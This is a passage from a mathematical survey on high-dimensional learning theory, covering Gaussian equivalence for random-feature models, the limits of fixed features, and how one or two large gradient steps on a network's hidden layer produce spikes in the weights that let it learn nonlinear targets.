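The nonlinear part of a feature is a fixed function of $x$, but it can be treated as independent noise because it is uncorrelated with $x$ and at most weakly correlated with a nonlinear part of the label. The first holds because components of different degrees are uncorrelated. For the second, take the target $h_2(u\cdot x)$. Its correlation with $h_2(w_i\cdot x)$ is $(w_i\cdot u)^2$, and the squares of all $N$ such correlations add up to about $3N/d^2$, or 0.01 at $N=d=300$. Even with unlimited samples, 300 random ReLU features could therefore explain only about 1% of the target's variance, and this share goes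 to zero as $N$ and $d$ grow in proportion. For the linear target $u\cdot x$, the corresponding sum is $N/d$, which does not shrink.

### Swapping one sample at a time

Matching covariances are not enough to prove that the errors agree, because the true features are not Gaussian and a general loss depends on more than covariances. Hu and Lu prove the agreement with a method that goes back to Lindeberg's proof of the central limit theorem. They start with the true features for all $n$ samples and replace them with their Gaussian versions one sample at a time. The training objective is the sum of the losses plus the penalty, and its minimum grows in proportion to $N$. There are $n$ replacements, so it is enough to show that each one changes the expected minimum by an amount that tends to zero.

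We compare the two versions of sample $k$ by first training without it. Adding the sample back raises the minimum by an amount that, to leading order, depends on its feature vector $\phi$ only through two numbers. These are the prediction $\phi\cdot a_{-k}$, where $a_{-k}$ are the output weights trained without sample $k$, and a quadratic form in $\phi$ whose matrix also comes from the problem without sample $k$. Since $\phi$ is independent of that matrix, the quadratic form concentrates around its mean, which is nearly the same for both versions because their covariances match.

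The prediction is a sum of $N$ weakly dependent terms. By a central limit theorem, the prediction and $u\cdot x$ are close to jointly normal as long as no output weight is much larger than the others. Hu and Lu do considerable work to prove that the output weights satisfy this condition. The limits of SGD for non-Gaussian inputs depended on a similar one. Up to logarithmic factors, each swap changes the expected minimum by at most order $1/\sqrt N$, so all $n$ swaps together change it by at most order $\sqrt N$, which is negligible next to a minimum of order $N$.

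This completes the argument for the training error. For the test error, they perturb the training objective and read off two slopes, as in the proof technique described earlier. These slopes give the variance of the prediction and its covariance with $u\cdot x$. This step assumes that the Gaussian model's objective has a differentiable limit.

The model's predictions are close to normally distributed only on samples left out of training. Hu and Lu plot the trained model's predictions on its own training samples, with $d=600$, $N=900$ and $n=1{,}800$, and the histograms are visibly not normal, especially when the penalty is small.

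### A floor for models with fixed features

In the limit, the features carry no information about the nonlinear part of the target. That part therefore acts like additional label noise with variance $g_2^2+g_3^2+\dots$. The excess test error cannot be lower than this variance, so the model cannot do better than the best linear function of the input. Ba and colleagues state the bound for ridge regression on three kinds of fixed features: random features, kernels that depend only on the angle or distance between inputs, and the neural tangent kernel, which linearises a network around its starting weights. The bound holds for any ridge penalty and any fixed ratios between $n$, $d$ and $N$.

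| Target $g(z)$ | Information exponent | Variance | Lowest possible excess test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(z,0)$ | 1 | 0.34 | 0.09 (27%) |
| $z^3$ | 1 | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| $z^2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 (100%) |

A single ReLU neuron with the right weights would fit the first target perfectly, but a model with a huge number of random ReLU neurons can explain only 27% of the variance. For any target with an information exponent of 2 or more, such a model does no better than predicting the average label.

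The error is usually above the floor, because the model also overfits the part of the target it cannot learn. For example, in ordinary linear regression with an intercept, noiseless ReLU labels and $n=2d$, the nonlinear part acts as label noise of variance 0.091, and training to convergence gives a test error of 0.18, twice that variance.

The floor exists because there are too few samples and features. There are about $d^2/2$ independent quadratic functions of $d$ inputs, or half a million for $d=1{,}000$, and if the number of samples is only proportional to $d$, there are far too few to determine which of these functions matter.

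Training the first layer does not necessarily help. Ba and colleagues prove that the equivalence, and therefore the floor, still holds after any fixed number of small gradient steps on the first layer if the output weights are then fitted to new data. The neurons move but stay nearly orthogonal. In simulations the equivalence can fail if this training goes on for longer, and a single large enough step breaks it, as the next section describes.

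### When samples and neurons grow like $d^2$

With $n$ and $N$ proportional to $d^2$, the model can learn quadratic functions, and only terms of degree 3 and above act as noise. One can still construct Gaussian features with the same covariance, now with a separate quadratic part. Wen and colleagues show that, for single-index targets, replacing the nonlinear features with these Gaussian ones predicts the errors correctly only if both the training and test losses are squared errors.

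Suppose the target is $h_2(u\cdot x)$. The trained model's prediction is a multiple of $h_2(u\cdot x)$ plus something close to normal noise. The first part is a shifted and rescaled square of a normal variable, so its distribution is lopsided, while the Gaussian model predicts a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. The expected squared error depends only on means and covariances, but the fraction of misclassified inputs depends on the whole distribution.

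If the quadratic part of the target is spread evenly over many directions, the prediction is approximately normally distributed and the replacement works for other losses as well. Wen and colleagues simulated one target of this kind and one whose quadratic part is not spread evenly, with $d=50$ and $n=1{,}250$. The Gaussian model predicts the same test error for both, but their actual test errors differed when either the training loss or the test loss was not squared.

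The fix is to keep $u\cdot x$ and $h_2(u\cdot x)$ unchanged and replace only the rest of the features with Gaussian ones. Wen and colleagues prove that this gives the right training and test errors for a broad class of losses. Their proof requires a polynomial activation whose linear coefficient shrinks slowly as $d$ grows, which they describe as a technical assumption.

### Which weights and features qualify

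The first-layer weights need not be Gaussian. *One-Bit Quantization for Random Features Models* (Akhtiamov, Ghane and Hassibi, 2025) replaces each random weight with its sign, suitably scaled. The rows of the weight matrix are still nearly orthogonal, so the feature covariance has the same form and the test error has the same limit. These weights take about 32 times less memory than 32-bit numbers. The theorem covers networks with several random layers, where the linear replacement applies to one layer after another, as *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (2023) had already shown for other weights. The 2025 theorem assumes an odd activation, more output weights than samples, and labels from a network with the same random layers.

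Near-orthogonality fails when a few large weights dominate each row. For example, if each neuron is connected to only a handful of inputs, two neurons that share an input have strongly correlated features, however large $d$ is. Guionnet and Piccolo (2025), in *Global law of conjugate kernel random matrices with heavy-tailed weights*, prove that for such sparse weights, and for weights with very heavy tails, the eigenvalues of the feature covariance have a different limiting distribution. They do not calculate the training or test error.

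Other work extends the equivalence to new kinds of features and training data, but only partly with proofs. Kanazawa (2026), in *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features*, treats networks with complex weights and activations. The linear part of a feature can then contain both $w\cdot x$ and its complex conjugate, each with its own coefficient. Kanazawa proves that the replacement gives the right eigenvalue distribution, and conjectures that it also holds for other quantities such as errors. Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*, train on the target's values and its gradients along a few random directions. Their version of the equivalence relies partly on numerical evidence. Their formulas show that the gradient data can make predictions of the function worse when the model has many more weights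 than samples.

### Which inputs qualify

The equivalence does not require Gaussian inputs. *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression* (2023) extends it for ridge regression to a broader class of input distributions. Akhtiamov and colleagues require only that smooth functions of the input fluctuate as little as they would for a Gaussian vector, and that no direction has a much larger variance than the others.

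Inputs whose length varies a lot do not satisfy such conditions. If each input is a Gaussian vector times its own random scale, then $w\cdot x$ is normal only for a fixed scale, and the coefficients $\mu_0$, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ depend on that scale. In their review of earlier work, Wen and colleagues report that replacing a mixture of Gaussian clusters with a single Gaussian of the same covariance gives the wrong test error if the target is correlated with the cluster centres or if the clusters have different covariances.

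*The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2024) shows that a Gaussian approximation can fail for linear classifiers even when it uses a separate Gaussian for each class. In the paper's model, the input is a combination of many independent factors, and the averages of a few of them depend on the class. Training aligns the classifier with these few factors, so its output contains a few large terms and the central limit theorem no longer makes it normal.

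For example, suppose that one factor has mean 1.5 in one class and $-1.5$ in the other, plus noise of variance 1, and that a classifier uses the factor's sign. If the noise is normal, the classifier gets 6.7% of inputs wrong. If the noise is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, it gets none wrong. The means and covariances are the same in both cases.

Mai and Liao prove that the Gaussian mixture gives the right errors if the informative factors are normal within each class. The other factors can have any symmetric distribution with a bounded fourth moment. Squared loss is again a special case, because training with it uses only the means and covariances. A classifier trained with squared loss on the real data therefore has the same error, on any given test set, as one trained on the matching Gaussian mixture. Squared loss is the best choice for Gaussian mixtures, but it cannot exploit the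 shape of the noise, so another loss can do better when the informative factors are not normal.

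## One and two gradient steps on the hidden layer

A network with a fixed random hidden layer can learn only the linear part of its target when samples and width are proportional to the dimension. One gradient step on the hidden layer can overcome this limit for some targets if the step is large. Exact formulas exist for this case because the first gradient is approximately rank one.

### The training procedure

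Take the two-layer network

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x),$$

with random hidden weight vectors $w_i$ of length one and random output weights $a_i$ of typical size $1/\sqrt N$, so that the squares of the $a_i$ add up to about one. The factor in front keeps the starting predictions close to zero. The labels come from a single-index target, $y=g(u\cdot x)+\varepsilon$. As before, $c_k$ and $g_k$ are the Hermite coefficients of $\sigma$ and $g$. The activation has mean zero ($c_0=0$) and a linear part ($c_1\neq0$).

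Training has two stages.

1. With the output weights held fixed, every hidden weight vector takes one gradient step on $n$ samples:

$$w_i\;\to\; w_i+\eta\,G_i,\qquad G_i=\frac{a_i}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n\big(y_j-f(x_j)\big)\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x_j)\,x_j.$$

2. The hidden layer then stays fixed, and ridge regression fits new output weights to $n$ fresh samples.

Ba and colleagues introduced this analysis in the proportional limit. They compare the procedure to pretraining a representation on one data set and fitting an output layer on another.

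### Why the first gradient has almost rank one

Two replacements simplify $G_i$. The starting predictions $f(x_j)$ are tiny, so the residual is close to the label. And since $w_i\cdot x_j$ is a standard normal variable $z$, the slope $\sigma'(w_i\cdot x_j)$ fluctuates around its mean, which equals $\mathbb E[z\sigma(z)]=c_1$ (Stein's lemma). Together they give

$$G_i\approx c_1a_i\,\hat u,\qquad \hat u=\frac1nX^\top y.$$

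All the neurons move along the same direction $\hat u$, by different amounts. This is the direction that one gradient step finds in linear regression, so the hidden layer starts by fitting a linear model to the labels.

The remainder consists mainly of the fluctuations of the slope. Stack the $G_i$ as the rows of a matrix $G$, and let $S$ be the $N\times n$ matrix with entries $\sigma'(w_i\cdot x_j)-c_1$. The main part of the remainder is then

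$$\frac1n\,\mathrm{diag}(a)\;S\;\mathrm{diag}(y)\;X,$$

where $\mathrm{diag}$ puts a vector on the diagonal of a matrix. The operator norm of a product is at most the product of the operator norms. Both $S$ and $X$ have norms of order $\sqrt n$, the largest $|a_i|$ is at most of order $\log n/\sqrt n$, and the largest label is at most of order $\log n$. The whole expression is therefore at most of order $\log^2n/\sqrt n$. The rank-one part has norm $|c_1|\,\|\hat u\|$, which is of order one. Ba and colleagues prove the resulting bound, that the relative error of the rank-one approximation is at most a constant times $\log^2n/\sqrt n$, with probability tending to one.

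The remainder is small only in operator norm. Its squared entries add up to about

$$\gamma\;\mathbb E[y^2]\;\mathbb E\big[(\sigma'(z)-c_1)^2\big],$$

which is of order one, like the squared entries of the rank-one part. The rank-one part concentrates all of this in one direction, whereas the remainder spreads it over about $n$ directions. With the largest step sizes considered below, this diffuse part can no longer be ignored.

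### When a spike appears in the weights

After the step, the hidden weight matrix is the random starting matrix $W_0$ plus a rank-one matrix of operator norm

$$\theta=\eta\,|c_1|\,\|\hat u\|,\qquad \|\hat u\|^2\to g_1^2+\gamma\,\mathbb E[y^2].$$

The singular values of $W_0$ form a bulk that ends at $1+\sqrt{N/d}$. A weak rank-one matrix disappears inside this bulk, and a strong one pushes a single singular value out of it. This sudden change is known as the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. For step sizes that stay constant as the problem grows, Ba and colleagues show that it happens at

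$$\theta=(N/d)^{1/4}.$$

Above the threshold, the largest singular value tends to $\sqrt{(1+\theta^2)(N/d+\theta^2)}/\theta$. The squared overlap between its singular vector in input space and the true direction $u$ tends to

$$\rho^2\left(1-\frac{N/d+\theta^2}{\theta^2(1+\theta^2)}\right),\qquad \rho=\frac{|g_1|}{\sqrt{g_1^2+\gamma\,\mathbb E[y^2]}}.$$

The number $\rho$ is the limiting overlap between $\hat u$ and $u$, and the bracket is the squared overlap between the singular vector and $\hat u$. Below the threshold, the overlap with $u$ tends to zero. (The published formula for $\theta$ leaves out the label noise, which belongs in $\mathbb E[y^2]$.)

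Moniri and colleagues simulate a network with $n=1{,}000$, $d=300$, $N=500$, a ReLU activation shifted to have mean zero, the target $g(z)=z+z^2-1$ and noise variance 0.5. Here $g_1=1$ and $\mathbb E[y^2]=1+2+0.5=3.5$, so

$$\rho=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.3\times3.5}}\approx0.70.$$

The quadratic part of the target triples its variance without contributing to $g_1$, so for $\hat u$ it acts as extra label noise. For these numbers the formulas give a threshold at $\eta\approx1.59$:

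| Step size $\eta$ | Largest singular value | Overlap with $\hat u$ | Overlap with $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 (edge of the bulk) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.35 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 7.35 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

A larger step aligns the singular vector more closely with $\hat u$, but $\hat u$ itself has an overlap of only 0.70 with the target direction. Increasing that overlap requires more samples in the first stage.

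### Constant steps and steps of order √N

With a constant step size, the change in the weight matrix has an operator norm comparable to that of $W_0$, but each neuron, which starts as a vector of length one, moves only a distance of order $1/\sqrt N$. With a step of order $\sqrt N$, each neuron moves a distance of order one. With still larger steps, the inputs to the activations grow without bound.

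Gaussian equivalence still holds after a gradient step of constant size, and so does the lower bound on the excess test error that applies to fixed features. For odd activations, Ba and colleagues calculate how much the step reduces the limiting test error of ridge regression. The reduction is positive for every ratio of samples, width and dimension and for every ridge penalty, as long as $c_1$, $g_1$ and $\eta$ are nonzero. This includes step sizes below the spike threshold, so the network can have learned something even when there is no isolated singular value. The improvement grows with the step size when $n/d$ is very large and vanishes when $N/d$ is very large.

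For random features, the eigenvalues of the feature covariance are enough, because the target is independent of the weights and one can average over its direction. After the step, the weights contain a noisy copy of that direction, so the proof must also account for the alignment between the target and the weight matrix.

The equivalence eventually fails when small steps are repeated. In a simulation with ReLU networks, $d=512$ and $\eta=0.1$, the networks began to learn the nonlinear part of the target after about 30 steps, and the Gaussian prediction of the test error was then too high.

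A single step of order $\sqrt N$ can do this at once. Suppose that the first batch is much larger than $d$, so that $\hat u$ is close to $g_1u$. Neuron $i$ then computes

$$\sigma(\kappa_iz+w_i\cdot x),\qquad z=u\cdot x,\quad \kappa_i=\eta\,c_1g_1a_i,$$

where $\kappa_i$ is of order one. The $w_i\cdot x$ are nearly independent standard normal numbers, so averaging many neurons with $\kappa_i$ close to some value $\kappa$ gives a smooth nonlinear function of $z$, namely $\mathbb E_{z'}[\sigma(\kappa z+z')]$. Because the $a_i$ are Gaussian, the network contains neurons for every value of $\kappa$. How well the best such average fits the target is

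$$T=\min_\kappa\;\mathbb E_z\Big[\big(g(z)-\mathbb E_{z'}\,\sigma(\kappa z+z')\big)^2\Big].$$

For bounded activations and $n/d$ above some constant, Ba and colleagues prove that the excess test error of ridge regression with a suitably small penalty is at most

$$10\,T+C\left(\sqrt{T\,\frac dn}+\frac dn\right).$$

If the target and the activation are both the error function, then $\kappa=\sqrt3$ reproduces the target exactly and $T=0$. The excess error is then at most of order $d/n$, whereas the best linear model leaves 0.040 of the target's variance of 0.465 unexplained, however many samples it has. The network also beats the linear model if both functions are tanh. For the softplus function, a smooth version of ReLU, $T$ is about 0.03, and in simulations the error did not vanish even with the largest steps. The bound cannot predict an error curve, since $C$ is unspecified and the factor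 10 is not optimised, but it proves that a network trained for one step can beat every linear model.

### Steps that grow like a power of n

Moniri and colleagues study the range between these two scales, where $\eta$ grows like $n^\alpha$ with $0<\alpha<1/2$. In the second stage, the feature of neuron $i$ on a fresh input $x$ is approximately

$$\sigma\big(w_i\cdot x+\eta\,c_1a_i\,(\hat u\cdot x)\big).$$

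Expanding $\sigma$ in Hermite polynomials, and each polynomial in powers of the second term, gives three kinds of terms. Terms without $\eta$ form the untrained features. Mixed terms contain both $w_i\cdot x$ and $\hat u\cdot x$. They keep the irregular signs of the untrained features but shrink by a power of $\eta/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms, so they are negligible next to the bulk. The pure powers of the second term are

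$$\frac{c_k}{\sqrt{k!}}\,c_1^k\,\eta^k\,a_i^k\,(\hat u\cdot x)^k.$$

For each $k$, this is a rank-one matrix over samples and neurons. The vector of the $(\hat u\cdot x)^k$ over the $n$ samples has length of order $\sqrt n$, and the vector of the $a_i^k$ has length of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. Relative to the bulk, whose operator norm is of order $\sqrt n$, the $k$-th term therefore has size

$$n^{k\alpha-(k-1)/2}.$$

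It grows if $\alpha>\frac{k-1}{2k}$ and vanishes if $\alpha$ is smaller. For $\alpha=0.29$, the value in the simulation above, this gives:

| Term | Survives if $\alpha$ exceeds | Relative size at $\alpha=0.29$ | At $n=1{,}000$, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $\hat u\cdot x$ | 0 | $n^{0.29}$ | 7.4 |
| Quadratic, $(\hat u\cdot x)^2$ | 1/4 | $n^{0.08}$ | 1.7 |
| Cubic, $(\hat u\cdot x)^3$ | 1/3 | $n^{-0.13}$ | 0.4 |

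The linear and quadratic terms survive, but the cubic term does not. This matches the two isolated singular values that Moniri and colleagues find in the trained feature matrix. In the limit, the corresponding singular vectors over the samples span the same space as $\hat u\cdot x$ and $(\hat u\cdot x)^2$.

A quadratic term appears only if $c_2\neq0$. An odd activation such as tanh has no even coefficients, so its first nonlinear term is the cubic one, at $\alpha=1/3$.

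The same thresholds show how training breaks Gaussian equivalence. The equivalence requires the powers $(w_i\cdot w_j)^k$ of the overlaps between different neurons to be negligible for $k\ge2$. The gradient step adds $\eta^2c_1^2a_ia_j\|\hat u\|^2$, a term of order $n^{2\alpha-1}$, to each overlap. The $k$-th power of this term is a rank-one $N\times N$ matrix of operator norm $n^{1+k(2\alpha-1)}$, which is the square of the relative size above. For $k=2$, this norm grows with $n$ once $\alpha$ exceeds $1/4$. Below that value, the only non-negligible new term is linear in the input, and the network still cannot learn nonlinear functions.

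### How much the surviving terms improve the fit

Let $F_0$ be the untrained feature matrix on the fresh samples and $X'$ the matrix of fresh inputs. Ridge regression with labels $y$ and features $F_0$ reaches a minimum objective, penalty included, of $\lambda\,y^\top Ry$ with $R=(F_0F_0^\top+\lambda nI)^{-1}$. The improvement depends on the limits of two traces,

$$T_1=\lim\,\mathrm{tr}\,R,\qquad T_2=\lim\,\frac1d\,\mathrm{tr}\big(X'^\top RX'\big).$$

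In this notation, the reduction of the ridge objective that Moniri and colleagues prove is

$$\lambda T_2\,g_1^2\,\rho^2$$

when one term survives, and

$$\lambda T_2\,g_1^2\,\rho^2+\tfrac23\,\lambda T_1\,g_2^2\,\rho^4$$

when two do.

With untrained features, the linear part of the target contributes $\lambda T_2g_1^2$ to the objective and the quadratic part contributes $\lambda T_1g_2^2$. The first surviving term removes a fraction $\rho^2$ of the linear contribution, and the second removes a fraction $\frac23\rho^4$ of the quadratic one. These fractions are 49% and 16% in the simulated example, and would be 100% and 67% with an unlimited first batch. The factor 2/3 appears because the new feature is $(\hat u\cdot x)^2$ rather than a centred quadratic. A third of this feature's mean square comes from its constant part, and the target has no constant part.

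The test error improves in a similar way, by

$$\Gamma_1\,g_1^2\,\rho^2\qquad\text{or}\qquad \Gamma_1\,g_1^2\,\rho^2+\tfrac12\,\Gamma_2\,g_2^2\,\rho^4,$$

where $\Gamma_1$ and $\Gamma_2$ depend on the activation, the penalty and the ratios between $n$, $d$ and $N$, but not on the target.

The exact step size does not appear in any of these expressions, because a surviving term is infinitely strong in the limit. The limiting errors are therefore piecewise constant in $\alpha$, with jumps at $1/4$, $1/3$, $3/8$ and so on. The theorems do not cover these thresholds.

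To isolate the quadratic term, Moniri and colleagues compare two targets with the same $g_1$ and $\mathbb E[y^2]$. One is linear with noise of variance 1, and the other replaces the noise with a quadratic function of variance 1. For $\alpha$ below $1/4$, training and test errors fall as the network learns the linear part of each target. Between $1/4$ and $1/3$, the errors for the two targets separate because only one has a quadratic part to learn.

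If $g_1=0$, then $\rho=0$ and every gain vanishes, including the quadratic one. The quadratic feature is the square of a projection on $\hat u$, so it does not help if $\hat u$ is unrelated to the target.

### Exact test error at the largest scale

When $\eta$ is of order $\sqrt N$, every power of $\hat u\cdot x$ remains non-negligible, so finitely many spikes no longer describe the features. In *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024) replace the trained network with a spiked random features model, whose hidden weights are a random matrix plus one rank-one spike. Only the output weights of this model are trainable.

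They start with all output weights equal, $a_i=1/\sqrt N$, and noiseless labels. With $\eta=s\sqrt N$ for a constant $s$, three numbers determine the equivalent model:

- the strength of the spike, $r=s\,c_1\|\hat u\|$,
- its overlap $\rho$ with the target direction,
- the squared length of the random part of each weight vector, $1+s^2\gamma\,\mathbb E[g^2]\,\mathbb E[(\sigma'(z)-c_1)^2]$.

The squared length exceeds 1 because a step of this size makes the diffuse remainder of the gradient comparable to the starting weights. For a tanh network and target with $s=2.5$ and a first batch of $2.5d$ samples, the formulas give $r=1.10$, $\rho=0.84$ and a squared length of 1.10.

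The model then has a Gaussian equivalent that depends on the input's position along the spike. Write $\kappa=\hat u\cdot x/\|\hat u\|$ for this position, and let $W$ be the random part of the weights. The features behave like

$$\mu_0(\kappa)\,\mathbf 1+\mu_1(\kappa)\,Wx+\mu_2(\kappa)\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is independent normal noise. For untrained features, the three coefficients are constants. Here they are functions, for example $\mu_0(\kappa)=\mathbb E[\sigma(z+r\kappa)]$, with $z$ a normal variable whose variance is the squared length above. The network can therefore express nonlinear functions of $\kappa$, but only linear functions of the directions perpendicular to the spike. Cui and colleagues show this with tanh networks at $d=N=2{,}000$. As the first batch grows from nothing to $2.5d$ samples, the trained network's output along the target direction changes from a straight line to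 a close approximation of the tanh curve.

Cui and colleagues derived their test-error formula with the replica method, which is not rigorous, and treated the diffuse remainder as equally strong in all directions. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024) address both points in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*. If the first batch has at least of order $d^{1+\epsilon}$ samples for some $\epsilon>0$, the trained weights equal the starting weights plus a spike along the true direction $u$, up to a matrix whose operator norm tends to zero. In this regime they prove the exact limit of the test error as the second batch, the width and the dimension grow in proportion. If the first batch is only proportional to $d$, they show that the remainder is stronger in some directions than in others. The spiked model is then an approximation, although Cui and colleagues found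 it close for every common activation they tried.

The theorem of Dandi and colleagues also allows the starting output weights to take several different values, which affects what the network can learn. If all of them are equal, every neuron moves by the same amount and $\mu_0(\kappa)$ has a single shape, which ridge regression in the second stage can only rescale. With several values, the neurons fall into groups with different shapes, which the regression can combine. According to their formulas, a step at the largest scale changes the whole spectrum of the features and lengthens its tail, as experiments on trained networks had found, whereas a step with $\alpha<1/2$ adds a few isolated singular values to an unchanged bulk.

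### A second step

One gradient step learns only a single direction, even if the label depends on several, and it requires the target to have a linear part. In *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, Moniri and Hassani (2026) examine which of these limitations a second step removes. Their target is a sum of single-index functions along perpendicular directions, and the step sizes grow like $N^{\alpha_1}$ and $N^{\alpha_2}$, with both exponents below $1/2$. They use the correlation between predictions and labels as the training objective. For the first step, this is effectively the same as squared loss, because the starting predictions are close to zero.

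In the second gradient, the slope is $\sigma'\big(w_i\cdot x+\eta_1c_1a_i(\hat u\cdot x)\big)$. Averaging it over $w_i\cdot x$ gives a power series in $\eta_1a_i(\hat u\cdot x)$ instead of the constant $c_1$. The second gradient is therefore a sum of rank-one terms, up to a small remainder, and the $k$-th term points along

$$\hat u_k=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n y_j\,(\hat u\cdot x_j)^k\,x_j.$$

For $k=0$ this is the same kind of linear estimate as in the first step. For larger $k$, it weights each label by a power of the prediction that the first step's linear model makes for that sample. After multiplication by the step size, the $k$-th term has operator norm of order

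$$\eta_2\,\eta_1^k\,N^{-k/2}=N^{\alpha_2-k(1/2-\alpha_1)},$$

so it matters as long as $k\le\alpha_2/(1/2-\alpha_1)$. The number of new directions is the whole part of this ratio, up to a limit set by the degree of the activation. With exponents 0.3 and 0.4 there are two, and with 0.4 and 0.4 there are four. If $\alpha_1+\alpha_2<1/2$ there are none, and two steps on the same batch act like one step of size $\eta_1+\eta_2$. A constant first step therefore always leaves the second step without new directions, however large the second step is within the allowed range.

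Whether the new directions are useful depends on the data. Take a target with one direction $u$, and write $z=u\cdot x$. If both steps use the same batch, then

$$u\cdot\hat u_k\;\to\;\mathbb E\big[z\,y\,(\gamma y+g_1z+\zeta)^k\big],$$

where $\zeta$ is independent normal noise with variance $\gamma\,\mathbb E[y^2]$. If the second step uses fresh samples, the term $\gamma y$ is absent (and the noise variance reflects the smaller batches). This term is the share of its own label that each training sample gets back in its prediction, which caused the generalisation gap after one step of linear regression. Here it is useful, because it multiplies the label by itself, and powers of the label can have a linear part even if the label has none.

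For the noiseless target $g(z)=z^3-3z$, the information exponent is 3 and $g_1=0$. On fresh samples the limit is zero for every $k$. On reused samples it is zero for $k=1$, but for $k=2$ it equals

$$\gamma^2\,\mathbb E\big[z\,(z^3-3z)^3\big]=324\,\gamma^2.$$

Moniri and Hassani confirm the difference in a simulation with a tanh network, $n=40{,}000$, $d=14{,}000$, $N=20{,}000$ and exponents 0.3 and 0.4. When both steps used the same batch, the second singular vector of the weights aligned with $u$, but with fresh samples no singular vector did. In both cases the top singular vector was $\hat u$, which for this target is pure noise. Because tanh has no quadratic coefficient, the $k=1$ term vanishes and the weights had only two isolated singular values.

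Reuse does not help with every target. If $g$ is even, as in phase retrieval, flipping the sign of $z$ leaves $y$ unchanged and reverses the sign of the expected value above, so the limit is zero for every $k$. Moniri and Hassani assume polynomial activations and targets, and their theorems describe the weights but not the test error.

### Deep linear networks

The results so far concern one hidden layer and inputs with no preferred direction. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, drop the nonlinearity to study depth and structured inputs. They train all layers of a deep linear network for one step, let the width go to infinity, and then let $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion, with $n<d$.

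For each layer $\ell$, they calculate the matrix of similarities between the training inputs as that layer represents them. Before training it is $K=XX^\top/d$ in every layer. After the step it is

$$K+q_\ell\,Kyy^\top K,\qquad q_\ell=\frac{\eta^2}{n^2}\,\frac{\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)}{6}.$$

Every layer gains one rank-one term that depends on the labels, and this term is stronger in later layers. The fraction is 1 in the first layer and 385 in the tenth, so a step about 20 times smaller has the same effect in the tenth layer. With a fixed number of layers, the effect remains in the limit only if $\eta$ is at least of order $\sqrt d$.

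Kernel ridge regression with the new similarities gives the old predictions multiplied by one constant. With penalty $\lambda$ and $M=K+\lambda I$, the formula for a rank-one change of an inverse gives this constant as

$$1+\frac{\lambda\,q_\ell\;y^\top KM^{-1}y}{1+q_\ell\;y^\top KM^{-1}Ky}.$$

It is never below 1, and it equals 1 without a penalty. Feature learning in this model therefore partly reverses the shrinkage that ridge regression causes, which reduces the bias but also amplifies noise.

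For inputs with equal variance in all directions, Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that no step size and penalty beat ordinary ridge regression with the best penalty. They then give the inputs extra variance $\nu$ along one direction, so that the variance there is $1+\nu$. Let $b$ be the component of the target along that direction. With $\psi=n/d$, the trained features have a provable advantage over ridge with any penalty if

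$$\frac{(1+\nu\psi)^2}{\nu(1+\nu)(1-\psi)^2}<\frac{b^2}{\tau^2}<\frac{(1+\nu\psi)^3}{\nu(1+\nu)(1-\psi)^3}.$$

For $\psi=0.2$ and $\nu=10$, the signal-to-noise ratio $b^2/\tau^2$ must be between 0.13 and 0.48. As $\nu$ grows, the upper limit goes to infinity and the lower limit falls to $\psi^2/(1-\psi)^2$, or 0.06 in this example. The advantage also disappears if the target has no component along the high-variance direction.

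## Training times that grow with the size of the problem

Most limit theorems for training fix the training time, send the size of the problem to infinity, and only then take the long-time limit, if at all. One reason is that the error bounds grow with time. But the order of the two limits can change the answer. Suppose a statistic follows $m(t)=e^t/\sqrt d$ until it reaches 1. At any fixed $t$ it tends to zero as the dimension $d$ grows, so letting $t$ go to infinity afterwards still gives zero. If time instead grows as $t=\frac12\log d$, the statistic equals 1 for every $d$. For $d=10{,}000$, it reaches 1 by $t\approx4.6$.

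In linear regression, the order of the large-size and long-time limits usually makes no difference, because the slowest direction has eigenvalue $(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2$ and training is essentially over after a few multiples of $1/(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2$. This time scale is about 12 at $\gamma=0.5$, 380 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 40,000 at $\gamma=0.99$, and it diverges at $\gamma=1$. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (Li and Goldenfeld, 2026) describes this divergence as the critical slowing down of a phase transition, with the error curves for different $\gamma$ collapsing onto one curve after rescaling. At $\gamma=1$ the limiting test error never levels off, but at finite $n=d$ it does, though only when $t$ is of order $n^2$, because the smallest eigenvalue is of order $1/n^2$.

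### Escaping from zero overlap

Nonlinear targets can cause trouble at the very start of training. Take a single-index target $g(u\cdot x)$ and a student $g(w\cdot x)$ with the same function $g$ and a weight vector of length one. By the Hermite expansion, the expected squared error depends on the weights only through the overlap $m=w\cdot u$:

$$2\sum_{k\ge1}g_k^2\,(1-m^k)+\tau^2.$$

Its slope at small $m$ is $-2k\,g_k^2\,m^{k-1}$, where $k$ is now the target's information exponent. With steps of size $\eta/d$ and time $t$ equal to the number of steps divided by $d$, the overlap therefore starts out as

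$$\frac{dm}{dt}\approx\eta\,c\,m^{k-1},\qquad c=2k\,g_k^2.$$

If $k=1$, the overlap grows at once. If $k\ge2$, zero is a fixed point. A random starting vector has an overlap of order $1/\sqrt d$, which is zero in the limit, so the limiting equation predicts that the student never learns. At finite $d$ the student escapes, after a time that grows with $d$. For $k=2$ the overlap grows exponentially and escape takes a time of order $\log d$. For $k\ge3$ the drift alone would take a time of order $d^{(k-2)/2}/\eta$, or $d^{k/2}/\eta$ steps.

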